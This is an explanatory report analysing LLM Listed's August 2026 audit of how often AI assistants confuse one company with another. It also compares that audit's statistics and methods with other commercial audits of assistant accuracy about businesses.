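# How often AI assistants confuse one company with another: the LLM Listed study of August 2026 and the evidence around it

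## How AI assistants answer questions about a company, and how they go wrong

On 13 August 2026, LLM Listed reported in *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity confused 5% of 250 companies with another business and left important products or services out of 28% of their answers. LLM Listed sells companies help with how AI assistants describe them, and it used the same announcement to launch a paid service for finding and correcting such errors.

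The four products are AI assistants, programs that answer ordinary-language questions in prose. They are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Perplexity, made by the company of the same name. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. The model can therefore say a good deal about the world without looking anything up, and what it can say this way is its memory. The assistants can also use retrieval, fetching web pages or search results while the user waits and giving them to the model to answer from.

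People ask AI assistants about companies before they buy, hire or apply for a job, much as they would use a search engine. A search engine returns a list of pages, so the reader can see when a result is about a different firm with the same name. An assistant usually gives one continuous answer, and any information about different firms has to be separated before the reader sees it.

### From a name to an answer

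Suppose that a Smith Ltd in Leeds fits kitchens, that another Smith Ltd, in Cork, sells payroll software, and that a customer in Leeds types "What does Smith Ltd do?" (Both firms are imaginary.)

The question gives only a name, with no town, trade or registration number. Waikay's *Website Homonymy in LLMs* explains that a model has no index of businesses in which to look the name up, only statistical associations between fragments of text. Even a web address may not be enough to identify the company. Waikay reports that models associate bentley.com with the car maker, although the address belongs to Bentley Systems, which makes engineering software. It also asked four models about nissan.com, which an American named Uzi Nissan registered in 1994 for his computer business, and all four gave wrong facts. Waikay sells a tool for checking the information models have about a brand, and it doesn't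 report how many trials it ran, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur. An assistant may have clues beyond the question. ChatGPT, for instance, can estimate a user's location from the internet connection, which would favour the Leeds firm here but would mislead a Leeds customer who wanted the payroll company.

The model itself then generally chooses whether to answer from memory or search the web. According to Google's developer guide, Gemini analyses the question and determines whether a search could improve the answer. OpenAI writes in *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists, among Claude's reasons to search, information about particular organizations that might have changed. Perplexity says its content comes from the web at the time the user asks.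 By the makers' own accounts, a question about a small company should usually trigger a search.

But the assistant may not search. In early August 2026 the marketing firm Graphite asked ChatGPT 100 questions comparing products or companies, 100 times each. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* found signs of a search in 58% of the answers, but in only 31% for "What is the best texting service for business?" The search rate also changes over time. MediaPost's *Search Fills The Gaps For AI Chat* quotes figures from Semrush, a seller of search-marketing software, in which the share of ChatGPT sessions using search ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026. Neither measurement isolates questions like the one about Smith Ltd, but they suggest that a customer who asks twice may get an answer from memory once and from the web the next time. If the Cork firm has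 had years of press coverage and the Leeds firm almost none, the answer from memory may well describe the Cork firm's payroll software.

When the assistant does search, it usually rewrites the customer's question first. OpenAI gives the example of a user in San Francisco who asks for good restaurants nearby, which ChatGPT may turn into the query "top restaurants San Francisco". In the same way, the assistant might add "Leeds" to "What does Smith Ltd do?" If it doesn't, the payroll company may fill the results because more pages are about it. If the first query is poor, the assistant often doesn't try another, at least on a free account. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) found that ChatGPT's fast mode ran only one query more than eight times in ten, while the paid reasoning mode ran a median of six.

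RESONEO, a search agency, captured 1,249 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 and examined the data that passed between the service and the browser. For each search result, the model normally received a title, an address and roughly 200 characters of text. It opened about one page in 80, almost always in the paid reasoning mode. On free accounts, a quarter of the results about businesses and places arrived with no text. The model may therefore receive two results titled "Smith Ltd" without the town or registration number at the foot of each page that would tell them apart. For local businesses, ChatGPT also draws on listings from Yelp, TripAdvisor and Google Maps, and a listing can belong to a different company with the same name.

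Last, the model combines whatever it has into one answer. It can mix up two firms at this step, taking the trade from one page and the founder from another, and the answer will still read smoothly. Citations give a careful reader only limited help. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. RESONEO found that 85% of the links ChatGPT cited in its fast mode led to addresses that were not in the search results. Some came from maps and product cards, and the rest appeared to be company home pages whose addresses the model had written from memory. A link to the Leeds firm's own site can therefore appear beneath a sentence that isn't based on anything from that site.

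### Kinds of error

An answer about the Leeds firm can fail in several ways, and the differences affect what researchers can claim to have counted in an audit (a study that asks assistants set questions and checks the replies).

| Kind | What it is | Invented example for Smith Ltd of Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company confusion | The answer gives the identity or facts of a different, real company | "Smith Ltd sells payroll software." That is the Cork firm. |
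| Fabrication | A false statement that belongs to no real company | "Smith Ltd won the 2019 Northern Kitchen Prize." There is no such prize. |
| Omission | The answer leaves out an important product, service or fact | "Smith Ltd fits kitchens." Half its income comes from bathrooms. |
| Outdated fact | A statement that was once true of the right company | "Smith Ltd has a showroom in Harrogate." It closed in 2023. |
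| Non-answer | The assistant says that it does not know, or declines to say | "I have no reliable information about Smith Ltd." |

Real answers are harder to sort into confusion and fabrication. To mark an answer as confusion, an auditor has to find the other company. An auditor who has never heard of the Cork firm will record the payroll software as fabrication and undercount confusions. Auditors can also overcount them. If a model invents a founder called John Brown, an auditor may find a real company with a founder of that name and wrongly mark the answer as confusion.

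Many audits do not separate one kind of error from another. Seer Interactive, an American marketing agency, tested six AI products on questions about itself in May and June 2026. Its report, *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, sorts replies into accurate, inaccurate and no answer, and counts both outdated and plainly wrong replies as inaccurate. The most frequent example it lists is a San Diego office that Seer had closed, which appeared in 223 replies. A partial mention counts as accurate, so most omissions are not recorded as errors. A scheme like this can measure how often AI products give inaccurate answers, but not how often they confuse one company with another.

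Seer separates errors by origin. Some came from the model's training and couldn't be traced to a page, some came from an outdated page the assistant had just retrieved, and some came from the model drawing the wrong conclusion from Seer's own website. One case fits none of the labels in the table. Several assistants told Seer that its clients complained of high turnover among account managers, and Seer traced this to a single negative review from 2018. The review was real, but the assistants had presented one client's remark as Seer's general reputation.

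Confusion is the hardest of these errors to notice because each fact is true of some company. A non-answer is obvious, and a customer who looks up the Northern Kitchen Prize will find nothing and may grow suspicious. But a customer who looks up Smith Ltd and payroll software will find a company, a website and perhaps some satisfied clients, all of which seem to confirm the answer. The wording gives no warning either. Forrester (2026) writes in *When AI Has Nothing On Your Company, It Describes Someone Else* that the substitution "arrives at full confidence". Staff at the Leeds firm would spot the mistake at once, but they are not in the conversation. Ben Harper, who founded LLM Listed, argues that such errors also occur before a customer reaches the company's website, so its visitor statistics cannot register them. He uses this argument to sell a service, but it seems right.

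AI assistants can also confuse a company with one that isn't famous. When Waikay looked up Majestic, a name shared by a maker of search-marketing software and a British wine seller, its tool returned a description of a Canadian agency.

### Named questions and recommendation questions

A named question contains the company's name, as in "What does Smith Ltd do?" An auditor can check the reply against reference facts, such as the firm's website or its entry in a company register. A recommendation question, such as "Who should fit my kitchen in Leeds?", names no company and asks the assistant to suggest some. The main risk to Smith Ltd there is being left out. An omission is not an error in the same sense, because no assistant can list every kitchen fitter in Leeds and no register records which of them deserve a mention.

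The suggestions are also unstable, so a firm missing from one list may well appear in the next. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of the tracking company Gumshoe ran the same requests repeatedly. They found less than a one-in-100 chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would return the same set of brands twice, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

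PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* points out that most measurement counts how often businesses appear in answers. The audit it covers checked whether the statements attached to recommended businesses were true. Such checks matter for studying confusion between companies because an assistant can recommend a Leeds fitter but give a Cork firm's telephone number.

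Studies often mix questions about a named company with requests for recommendations. One of Seer's "comparative" prompts names Seer and asks how it compares with other agencies. Another asks only for marketing agencies based in Philadelphia, and it produced a long list that left Seer out. Seer discusses that result under its rate of non-answers, so the rate appears to include lists that omit the company as well as refusals to reply. LLM Listed's *87% Of UK Businesses Are Invisible In AI Search, New Study Finds*, from June 2026, is based on recommendation questions and doesn't measure whether assistants describe companies correctly. LLM Listed's August study reports on both identity and recommendations under a single headline about accuracy.

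### The AI visibility business

Companies pay AI visibility firms to measure or improve how assistants mention and describe them. The trade grew out of search engine optimization, the business of getting websites to rank well on Google. LLM Listed was founded in 2025, has two to nine staff and takes projects from $1,000, according to its profile on Clutch, a directory of agencies. The profile lists the firm in Scottsdale, Arizona, but its press releases carry a London dateline. The firm offers to track what assistants say about a client, rewrite the client's website in a form that models can use, and get the client mentioned on sites that assistants draw on. Its profile also advertises sending "hundreds of thousands of prompt chains" to language models to feature clients' brands. Larger firms sell related services. For example, Strategy&, a PwC consultancy, offers to assess how often assistants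 cite a brand and how accurately they represent it.

These firms publish most of the audits. They already put thousands of questions to assistants every day for their clients, so a study takes little extra work. Profound's *Where do inaccurate AI claims come from?* appeared four days after LLM Listed's announcement and analysed 158,000 claims from FactCheck, a product Profound had just released. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in June that Searchable had tested 165 London businesses. A startling percentage also gets a small firm into the trade press, where potential customers may see it. LLM Listed reported in June that 91% of the companies it examined showed no evidence of an AI visibility strategy, a figure that is close to a count of potential customers. The press is not always independent either, since Semrush owns Search Engine Land, one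 of the outlets that cover this research.

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public service broadcasters and other media organizations in 18 countries assessed how four assistants answered questions about current affairs. These organizations had a stake in the result because the assistants were misrepresenting their journalism, but they were not selling a solution to the problem.

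Figures from companies with a commercial interest can still be accurate, and some of the sharpest criticism of the trade's methods comes from inside it. Graphite, which advises companies on this kind of marketing, found that some tracking tools appear to force ChatGPT to search the web for every question, because customers like to see citations. For questions that never set off a search on their own, forcing one changed the share of answers naming a given brand by an average of 20 percentage points. In one test, Graphite found no sign of a search in 600 ordinary replies to six questions, but a popular tracking tool recorded a search in all 18 replies it collected to the same questions.

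## The LLM Listed study: findings, method and arithmetic

LLM Listed's *State of AI Business Accuracy Report 2026* assessed how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity described 250 companies from 20 industries, covering their identity, leadership, location, products, services, pricing and reputation. Web searches do not turn up the report itself, and the only public source for its figures seems to be the summary in the firm's press release of 13 August.

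### The published figures

The release contains eleven figures, and they are not all shares of the same thing.

| Finding | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant identified the company's core purpose correctly | 92% | Responses |
| The assistant identified the headquarters correctly | 85% | Responses |
| The assistant identified the founders correctly | 70% | Responses |
| The assistant omitted important products, services or specialist capabilities | 28% | Responses |
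| The assistant confused the company with a different business | 5% | Companies, according to the headline; unclear in the list of findings |
| All four assistants gave consistent recommendations | 46% | Companies |
| At least one assistant diverged materially from the others | 54% | Companies |
| Local businesses materially misunderstood, compared with national brands | 4 times as likely | Neither underlying rate is public |
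| The answer included specific prices | 23% | Pricing answers |
| The company's own website appeared as a source | 40% | Recommendation responses |
| Reddit appeared as a source | 35% | Recommendation responses |

The 46% and the 54% are one finding stated twice. The four assistants agreed on about 115 companies, and at least one differed from the others on the remaining 135 or so. The wording differs slightly, since the 46% concerns recommendations and the 54% concerns how an assistant "described or recommended" the company, but two separate measurements would be unlikely to add up to exactly 100%.

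If the assistants named the right founders in 70% of responses, they may have said they didn't know in some of the other 30% rather than naming the wrong people. When Seer Interactive analysed 28,123 responses about itself, it found that the AI products declined to answer 31% of the time and were mostly right when they did answer. The founder of a local business may not appear on any public web page, and company registers generally list directors rather than founders, so "I don't know" would sometimes be the best available reply. LLM Listed doesn't explain whether it scored such replies as failures or left them out of the percentage.

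LLM Listed reports that 23% of pricing answers gave specific figures, and that many of these looked speculative or had no clear link to an authoritative public source. At most 23% of pricing answers therefore contained a doubtful figure, and a doubtful figure may still be right, so the 23% isn't an error rate. The other 77% gave no specific price, which is what a careful assistant should do when asked about a kitchen fitter who quotes for each job.

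The 28% depends on what LLM Listed asked and what it considered important. An assistant that describes Smith Ltd of Leeds in one line will probably leave out the bathrooms, but that omission is harder to justify if it was asked for a full list of services. Without the questions and the marking rule, nobody can compare this rate with another audit's.

It is unclear whether the 5% is a share of companies or of responses. The headline and opening sentence of the release both refer to 5% of companies. In the list of findings, however, "5% confused the company with a different business" comes straight after a line about 28% of responses, so it reads most naturally as 5% of responses. The 92% for core purpose doesn't settle the question. The remaining 8% of responses are enough to allow either reading, and an assistant that described the wrong kitchen fitter would still get the core purpose right.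 LLM Listed probably meant 5% of companies, since the headline is more explicit.

### What LLM Listed disclosed about its method

LLM Listed discloses very little about the study beyond the number of companies and industries, the names of the assistants and the topics. It doesn't explain how it chose the companies, what it asked, how many times it asked, which versions of the assistants it used or whether they could search the web. It also doesn't identify the reference facts, who or what marked the answers, or the rule for deciding that an answer described a different business. The release doesn't name any of the companies that the assistants confused.

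Other marketing firms have been more open about their methods. Seer Interactive published examples of its prompts, the dates of its test and the number of responses. Lagonsin reported an audit of 165 London businesses by Searchable, which checked answers against official LinkedIn profiles and records at Companies House, the British company register.

The choice of companies could easily have changed the headline figure. Suppose the assistants confused 8% of local businesses and 2% of national brands, which would fit LLM Listed's fourfold difference if that difference applied to confusion. The overall rate would be 5% in a sample with equal numbers of each, 7.4% if nine-tenths were local businesses, and 2.6% if nine-tenths were national brands. A random draw from a company register would contain hardly any national brands, because very few businesses are nationally recognised. The sample would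 be different again if it came from companies already in touch with LLM Listed. The firm has offered a free "visibility scan" on the software site Product Hunt, and one commenter on its *LLM Listed* page there complained of having to give an email address to use it. Companies that sign up for such a scan may already suspect that assistants get them wrong. There is no evidence that LLM Listed drew its sample from them, but the firm hasn't ruled this out.

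The fourfold difference is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. If the assistants misunderstood 8 of 125 local businesses and 2 of 125 national brands, the 95% interval around the ratio of four would run from just below 1 to about 18, so the data would be compatible with no difference. If the counts were 40 and 10, the interval would be roughly 2 to 8, which is much better evidence. A higher error rate for local businesses is plausible in any case, because less has been written about them.

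The number of runs matters most for the finding about consistency. Harper, the founder, takes it to mean that ChatGPT may describe a company accurately while Gemini relies on older information. But the same assistant's answers can also vary between runs. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a study of 11,573 AI answers in which roughly half of the recommended brands changed, on several major platforms, when the researchers asked the same question twice. If LLM Listed asked each assistant once whether it would recommend a company, and each independently gave the same usual verdict about 82% of the time, all four verdicts would match for only 46% of companies (0.82⁴ + 0.18⁴ ≈ 0.45, and slightly more than 82% gives 0.46). Chance alone could therefore produce the published figure, even if the assistants had the same tendencies. Only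 repeated runs would separate the two explanations, and Harper seems to accept this when he advises companies to find out "whether important errors repeat".

The assistants probably searched the web for at least some of the recommendation questions, because company websites and Reddit appeared as sources in many of the responses. No similar information is public for the identity questions, where confusion would occur. Some tracking tools appear to force a search. If LLM Listed used one to collect its answers, they may differ from what an ordinary customer would see.

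### Who marked the answers

With one question on each of the seven topics, LLM Listed would have had 7,000 answers to mark. A firm with fewer than ten staff might well use a language model to mark them, as many researchers do. But an automatic marker misses some real errors and flags some answers that are fine. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw rate from such a marker is therefore generally biased.

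For a rare error, the false alarms can do more damage than the misses, because there are so many good answers to flag by mistake. Suppose that 2% of answers really confuse two companies. A marker that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others will report

0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7%,

which rounds to 5%. More than half of the reported confusions would be false alarms, although the marker was right about nearly every answer it read. The bias can also run the other way. If 10% of answers confused two companies and the marker recognised only half of them, with no false alarms, it would report 5% as well. That could happen with a human marker who had never heard of the Cork firm.

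*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends having people mark some of the same answers as the model, measuring how often the model makes each kind of mistake, and using those rates to correct the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks researchers to disclose the size of this human-marked set, the marker's measured quality, and confidence intervals with an explanation of what they cover. It also warns against assuming, without justification, that the marker is equally reliable on every model's answers. If a model did the marking for LLM Listed, some of the "meaningful differences" the study reports between assistants could come from the marker. The claim is also vague, because the release doesn't rank the four assistants.

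### Five per cent of companies, or of answers

Five per cent of 250 is 12.5, so the headline figure represents 12 or 13 companies. That is fewer than one per industry, and far too few to show which industries are most affected.

A different set of 250 companies would have given a somewhat different count. If the sample was random, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

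(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of companies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that about 95 in 100 intervals made this way would contain the true rate. For 12 companies the interval runs from 2.8% to 8.2%, and for 13 it runs from 3.1% to 8.7%. The true rate behind "one in 20" could therefore be as low as about one in 35 or as high as about one in 12. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. An unrepresentative choice of companies or inaccurate marking would add error that can't be estimated from the published figures.

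The next difficulty is the one that the wording of the release creates. The per-company rate is the share of companies with at least one confused answer, and the per-response rate is the share of individual answers that are confused. To see how far apart they can be, suppose that each of the four assistants gave one relevant answer about each company, making 1,000 answers, and that one confused answer out of four was enough to count the company. Let r be the chance that any single answer is confused. If errors are independent, so that a mistake by ChatGPT makes a mistake by Gemini no more likely, the chance that all four assistants get a company right is (1 − r)⁴. The per-company rate is then

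1 − (1 − r)⁴.

If the per-company rate is 5%, the per-answer rate r is about 1.3%, or 13 confused answers in 1,000. If r is 5%, the per-company rate is 18.5%, or about 46 companies out of 250, and the headline could have been "nearly one in five".

The result assumes that the assistants' errors are independent, and it changes if the assistants tend to get the same companies wrong. The two extremes are easy to calculate.

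| How the errors fall | If 5% of companies are affected | If 5% of answers are confused |
|---|---|---|
| No company is confused by more than one assistant | 1.25% of answers are confused | 20% of companies are affected |
| Errors are independent | 1.3% of answers | 18.5% of companies |
| All four assistants confuse the same companies | 5% of answers | 5% of companies |

The rule for counting a company as confused matters too. If LLM Listed required two or more assistants to make the mistake, 5% of companies would imply more confused answers than the independent case in the table. If one flagged answer was enough, a marker who wrongly flagged 1.3% of answers would report 5% of companies as confused even if the assistants had confused none.

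Collecting more answers per company raises the share of companies with at least one error. If 5% of answers are wrong and errors are still independent, asking each assistant twice would raise that share from 18.5% to 34%. Searchable collected more than 13,000 answers about its 165 businesses, or around 80 for each, and Lagonsin reports that 93% of the businesses received inaccurate descriptions. With 80 independent answers per business, an error rate of just over 3% would be enough to give 93% of businesses at least one wrong answer. Counting by business also changed the headline figure in the audit that PPC Land covered, where 24 incorrect claims about 182 recommended businesses became "1 in 9 businesses".

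### Why the errors probably cluster

Confusion mostly comes from features of the company, such as its name and press coverage, which are the same whichever assistant the customer uses. If firms in Leeds and Cork are both called Smith Ltd, the name is ambiguous for all four assistants. If the Leeds firm has almost no press coverage, all four models had little to learn from, and a web search by any of them may return the same pages about the Cork firm. All four are less likely to make mistakes about a well-documented firm with an unusual name.

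Suppose, for example, that 25 of the 250 companies are obscure or share a name, that each assistant has an even chance of confusing any one of these, and that no assistant ever confuses the other 225. The per-response rate is then 5%. At least one assistant will confuse about 23 of the 25 companies, so the per-company rate is 9.4%, roughly half what it would be if the assistants' errors were independent.

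Tests in other fields also suggest that language models fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on the other 1.6%, or about one in 60. If each model had a 50% chance of answering correctly and their errors were independent, all 15 would have failed on about one question in 33,000. Some questions were evidently hard for all the models, and some companies are presumably hard for all of them too.

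Models that fail on the same question tend to choose the same wrong answer. In the Colombian test, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on questions with three wrong options each. Two models guessing at random would agree on a third of the questions they both got wrong. The models tested agreed substantially more often, and two closely related ones from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. The four assistants in LLM Listed's study should agree less often because they come from different makers, though being among the better products should make agreement more likely.

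This evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, whereas a question about Smith Ltd has no fixed set of wrong answers, and search may lead the assistants to different pages. The figures therefore don't apply directly. Still, if ChatGPT describes the Cork firm, a customer who checks with Gemini has a fair chance of reading about the same firm again. Asking more models was a weak safeguard in the Colombian test, where a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%.

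If 5% of answers confuse two businesses, heavy clustering means that the errors affect fewer companies, but almost every assistant misdescribes those few. LLM Listed could show whether the errors it found were clustered by publishing, for each of the 12 or 13 companies, how many of the four assistants got it wrong.

### The firm's interest in the result

LLM Listed launched a service called Brand Protection with the study and presents it as a response to the findings. It says the service finds and addresses "false, outdated, misleading or commercially damaging information" that AI platforms produce about companies. The "commercially damaging" category is broader than the study, because accurate information can also damage a company commercially. A client might therefore pay for help with an answer that an auditor would mark as correct.

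LLM Listed's June study of "invisible" businesses covered 500 UK business websites and the same four assistants. Harper said then that businesses should ask "Does AI know we exist, trust us, and recommend us?" By August he saw the truth of ChatGPT's statements about a company as "a more urgent question". Each question matched the service the firm was promoting at the time.

The June figures are also hard to reconcile. LLM Listed reported that 87% of the companies failed to appear in recommendations for their main search terms, but that competitors outranked only 76%. At least 11% were therefore absent without being outranked, which is odd unless the assistants recommended no competitors in those cases. The June release also said that 8% of companies appeared consistently across all major platforms, while the August study reported consistent recommendations for 46%. The two studies used different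 samples, and perhaps different tests. If August's test counted companies that all four assistants ignored as consistent, that could explain the gap. LLM Listed hasn't published its definition of consistency for either study.

Harper's argument for taking the errors seriously doesn't depend much on the 5%. He points out that an assistant can understand the broad purpose of a business and still quote an old price, name a former executive or tell a customer that a product lacks a capability it has. The customer may then drop the company from a shortlist. His examples are all outdated facts, omissions or plain mistakes rather than mix-ups with another firm. Such errors are probably more common, and his reasoning holds for them whatever the true rate of confusion is. The study didn't measure how often customers leave because of them.

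LLM Listed's commercial interest is not evidence that it invented or altered its figures. The 5% is the smallest error rate in the release, and the firm also published a reassuring 92% for core purpose. If it had made up figures to frighten customers, it could have chosen worse ones. The interest more likely affected which result went into the headline, since mistaken identity makes a better story than an incomplete list of services. It may also have affected whether the firm published anything at all. A firm that sells corrections has little reason to announce that assistants usually get companies right, so reassuring studies may stay unpublished.

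The interest matters more for some figures than for others. Someone had to judge which omissions were "important", which misunderstandings were "material" and which recommendations were "broadly consistent", and a marker who expects to find problems can interpret these words to fit that expectation without being dishonest. Whether an answer describes a different business is a narrower question, at least when the marker can name the other business. The 5% is therefore less exposed to this bias than the 28% or the 54%, and LLM Listed could let readers check it by publishing a dozen or so answers alongside the companies they really describe.

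## Audits that ask about companies by name

Other firms have asked AI assistants about companies by name, and several describe more of their methods than LLM Listed does. They report rates of mistaken identity from zero to about 8%, which differ largely because the firms counted different things.

### Searchable's London test

The closest match to LLM Listed's study came out seven weeks earlier, in June 2026. Searchable, which sells software for tracking AI assistants' answers about brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 165 London businesses. Its questions covered location, size, services, specialties, website, founding year and phone number. It collected 13,365 answers, or 81 per business. Lagonsin reports that the assistants misattributed or confused the names of small and medium-sized firms at a rate of 4%, compared with 0.7% for large companies.

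Those two percentages are almost certainly shares of answers, although Lagonsin doesn't specify. If 0.7% were a share of companies, a single confused company would imply about 140 large companies in the sample. That would leave only about 25 small ones in a study that focused on small firms.

The gap between small and large companies is nearly sixfold, and LLM Listed found a fourfold gap in the same direction between local businesses and national brands. Searchable's rates also provide a rough check on LLM Listed's 5%. In a sample split evenly between small and large companies, they imply that about 2.4% of answers would confuse one company with another. If four assistants each gave one relevant answer per company, the share of companies affected would be 2.4% if the assistants always confused the same ones, and 9.4% if no two assistants ever confused the same one. LLM Listed's figure falls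 within that range if it is a share of companies, but the range is wide and would shift with a different mix of small and large companies.

Searchable's headline figure, 93% of businesses, is based on a much broader definition of error. Searchable marked an answer as inaccurate if it contained false information, listed at least 30% fewer essential services than the business offers, or failed to retrieve a fact in public records. One such answer among the 81 was apparently enough to count the business. *The AI accountability gap nobody is auditing for*, an essay on a search consultant's website, interprets the figure the same way and calls Searchable's data "vendor-run and directional".

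Assistants stated at least one false fact about only half of the small firms and 32% of the large ones. At least 43% of the businesses therefore counted toward the headline figure even though no assistant had said anything false about them. An assistant may have left out some services or failed to find a founding year. The rates were much lower when counted by answer, with false or missing information on key facts in about 11% of answers about small firms and 7% of those about large ones.

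The false facts also cluster in certain companies, as one would expect if some companies are hard for every assistant. Searchable reports a 5% fabrication rate for small firms. If that is a share of answers, each small firm received about four fabricated answers on average. Independent errors at that rate would have affected 98% of the firms, but only half received any, so those firms averaged about eight each. Presumably the assistants repeated the same errors, such as a wrong phone number or founding year.

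Some of the errors may be in the reference facts, which came from Companies House and LinkedIn. The assistants did worst on company size, website, founding year, phone number and services. Companies House records when a company was incorporated, which can be years after it began trading, and firms choose what to put on LinkedIn.

In another test, Searchable asked the same three assistants more than 72,000 questions about shops on British high streets and included the town or city in the prompts. 365 Retail's *Nearly Two-Thirds of UK High Street Retailers Suffer from AI Chatbot Inaccuracies* reports that the assistants attached the wrong brand to a shop's name in 2.5% of answers. Naming the town evidently doesn't prevent all such errors. It may well reduce them, but the fact that the rate was lower than for small London firms isn't evidence of that, because the two tests covered different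 businesses.

The high-street results also show that mix-ups between companies can be counted as other kinds of error. Searchable gives a single figure for website answers that led to a dead link, a lookalike site or a different business, which was about one in 15. One in 10 location answers gave the wrong postcode. Half of the wrong addresses were more than a kilometre from the shop, and 15% were at least 20 miles away. A wrong address nearby may be an old one, while an address in another city may belong to another branch or to another company with the same name. Overall, one answer in 16 was false, and 64% of the retailers had at least one false fact. In Leeds the share was 57%, according to Business Up North's *More than half of Leeds' high street retailers suffer*.

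### Finding the wrong business altogether

Insites, which sells marketing agencies a tool for auditing local businesses, ran the largest test. It asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about 10,000 local businesses in the United States and compared the answers with each business's Google Business Profile, the listing its owner maintains on Google. Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* reports that ChatGPT recognized 93.59% of the businesses and Perplexity 93.15%. ChatGPT got every checked detail right for 55.58% of the businesses it recognized, and Perplexity did so for 48.05% of those it recognized.

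Most of the mismatches were wrong phone numbers. ChatGPT also gave a wrong website for 15.59% of businesses and a wrong name for 6.38%. None of the details matched for 1.68% of businesses with ChatGPT and 1.04% with Perplexity. Insites calls these cases likely hallucinations and suggests that the assistants were describing an unrelated business or a competitor. It doesn't report trying to identify the other business, so some of the answers may be made up.

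The 1.68% also excludes confusion between companies with the same name. If ChatGPT describes Smith Ltd of Cork to someone who asked about Smith Ltd of Leeds, the name still matches. Insites would record the wrong phone number and website, but would count them with thousands of answers in which ChatGPT had the right firm and an old number. The true rate of confusion among these businesses could therefore be several times higher than 1.68%, but the published breakdown isn't detailed enough to tell.

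Insites' *The AI visibility benchmark* says its 10,000 businesses came from the firm's auditing platform, so businesses that no marketer has ever looked at are probably under-represented. The assistants were more accurate about businesses with many reviews, a complete Google profile, consistent directory listings and detailed websites, so a random sample of local businesses might well have produced worse results.

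AIMCLEAR, an American marketing agency, studied a single consumer brand, a client it doesn't name, in *Study Finds AI System Crediting Brand Trademarks to Rival Companies*. In May 2026, the agency asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar about the brand's products by their trademarked names. Claude credited trademarks to rival companies in 8.2% of its answers, usually in the first sentence. Gemini and Sonar never did so on the same prompts.

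AIMCLEAR put 76 questions to Claude in the final run, so 8.2% corresponds to only about six mistakes. (It isn't an exact fraction of 76, so the agency may have left out a few answers.) All the mistakes involved four trademarks, and for one of these Claude hedged between a rival and the true owner. But the same errors appeared in three runs over seven days.

AIMCLEAR also traced where the errors came from, which few other audits attempted. It checked 1,231 pages published by the brand's resellers and found that none of them credited a trademark to the wrong company. It concludes that the error arose inside Claude, which seems likely, although a crawl of one brand's resellers can't rule out a misleading page elsewhere on the web. AIMCLEAR also claims that the clean results from Gemini and Sonar show accurate attribution is "a vendor choice". This claim is weaker, because Sonar is built to search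 the web and the agency doesn't explain whether Claude could search. If it couldn't, the test compared Claude's memory with Sonar's web retrieval.

The choice of questions mattered too. In AIMCLEAR's first round, GPT-4o treated the brand's products as generic categories and left out the brand's name in 74.2% of its answers. In the final run, which used a narrower set of questions, the share was 6.8%. AIMCLEAR's founder, Marty Weintraub, said in MediaPost's *AI Found Crediting Brand Trademarks To Rivals* that companies need to monitor what assistants say about them, a service that agencies like his can charge for.

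A small Canadian study found no confusion. WebMax Canada (2026), a web design company that sells its own AI visibility service, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the Canadian assistant Augure on 16 real businesses. It published the results on 13 August, the same day as LLM Listed's announcement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each identified the right business in all 16 cases. Of the scorable facts each gave, Claude got 100% right, ChatGPT 99.2% and Gemini 96.9%. Augure answered only 17.8% of the fields, which WebMax Canada attributes largely to search failures during the test.

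WebMax Canada wrote its answer key before it questioned the assistants and kept the key separate from their answers. This reduces the risk that a marker reads a confident answer, looks up the facts afterward, and accepts a source that happens to agree with it. The result is reassuring about the 16 businesses tested, but the sample is too small to be more than weak evidence of the overall rate. If assistants confused 5% of all companies, a random sample of 16 would still contain no confused company 44% of the time.

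The most useful part of the study tested how assistants handle contradictory records. Seven of the 16 businesses had known conflicts in their public information, such as two different addresses or two versions of the company's history, and WebMax Canada scored whether each assistant noticed or preserved the conflict. ChatGPT scored 92.9%, Claude 64.3%, Gemini 28.6% and Augure 14.3%. Those percentages correspond to 13, 9, 4 and 2 points out of 14, so the gaps depend on a few judgements. Still, an assistant that picks one of two conflicting addresses without mentioning the other could also describe one of two companies called Smith Ltd without mentioning the other.

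### Which record counts as correct

A test of phone numbers shows how much an error rate can depend on the reference facts. Seer Interactive, the marketing agency that audited what assistants say about its own brand, separately put 178 questions of the form "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" to seven AI products. The products gave a number 91% of the time, according to the agency's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*.

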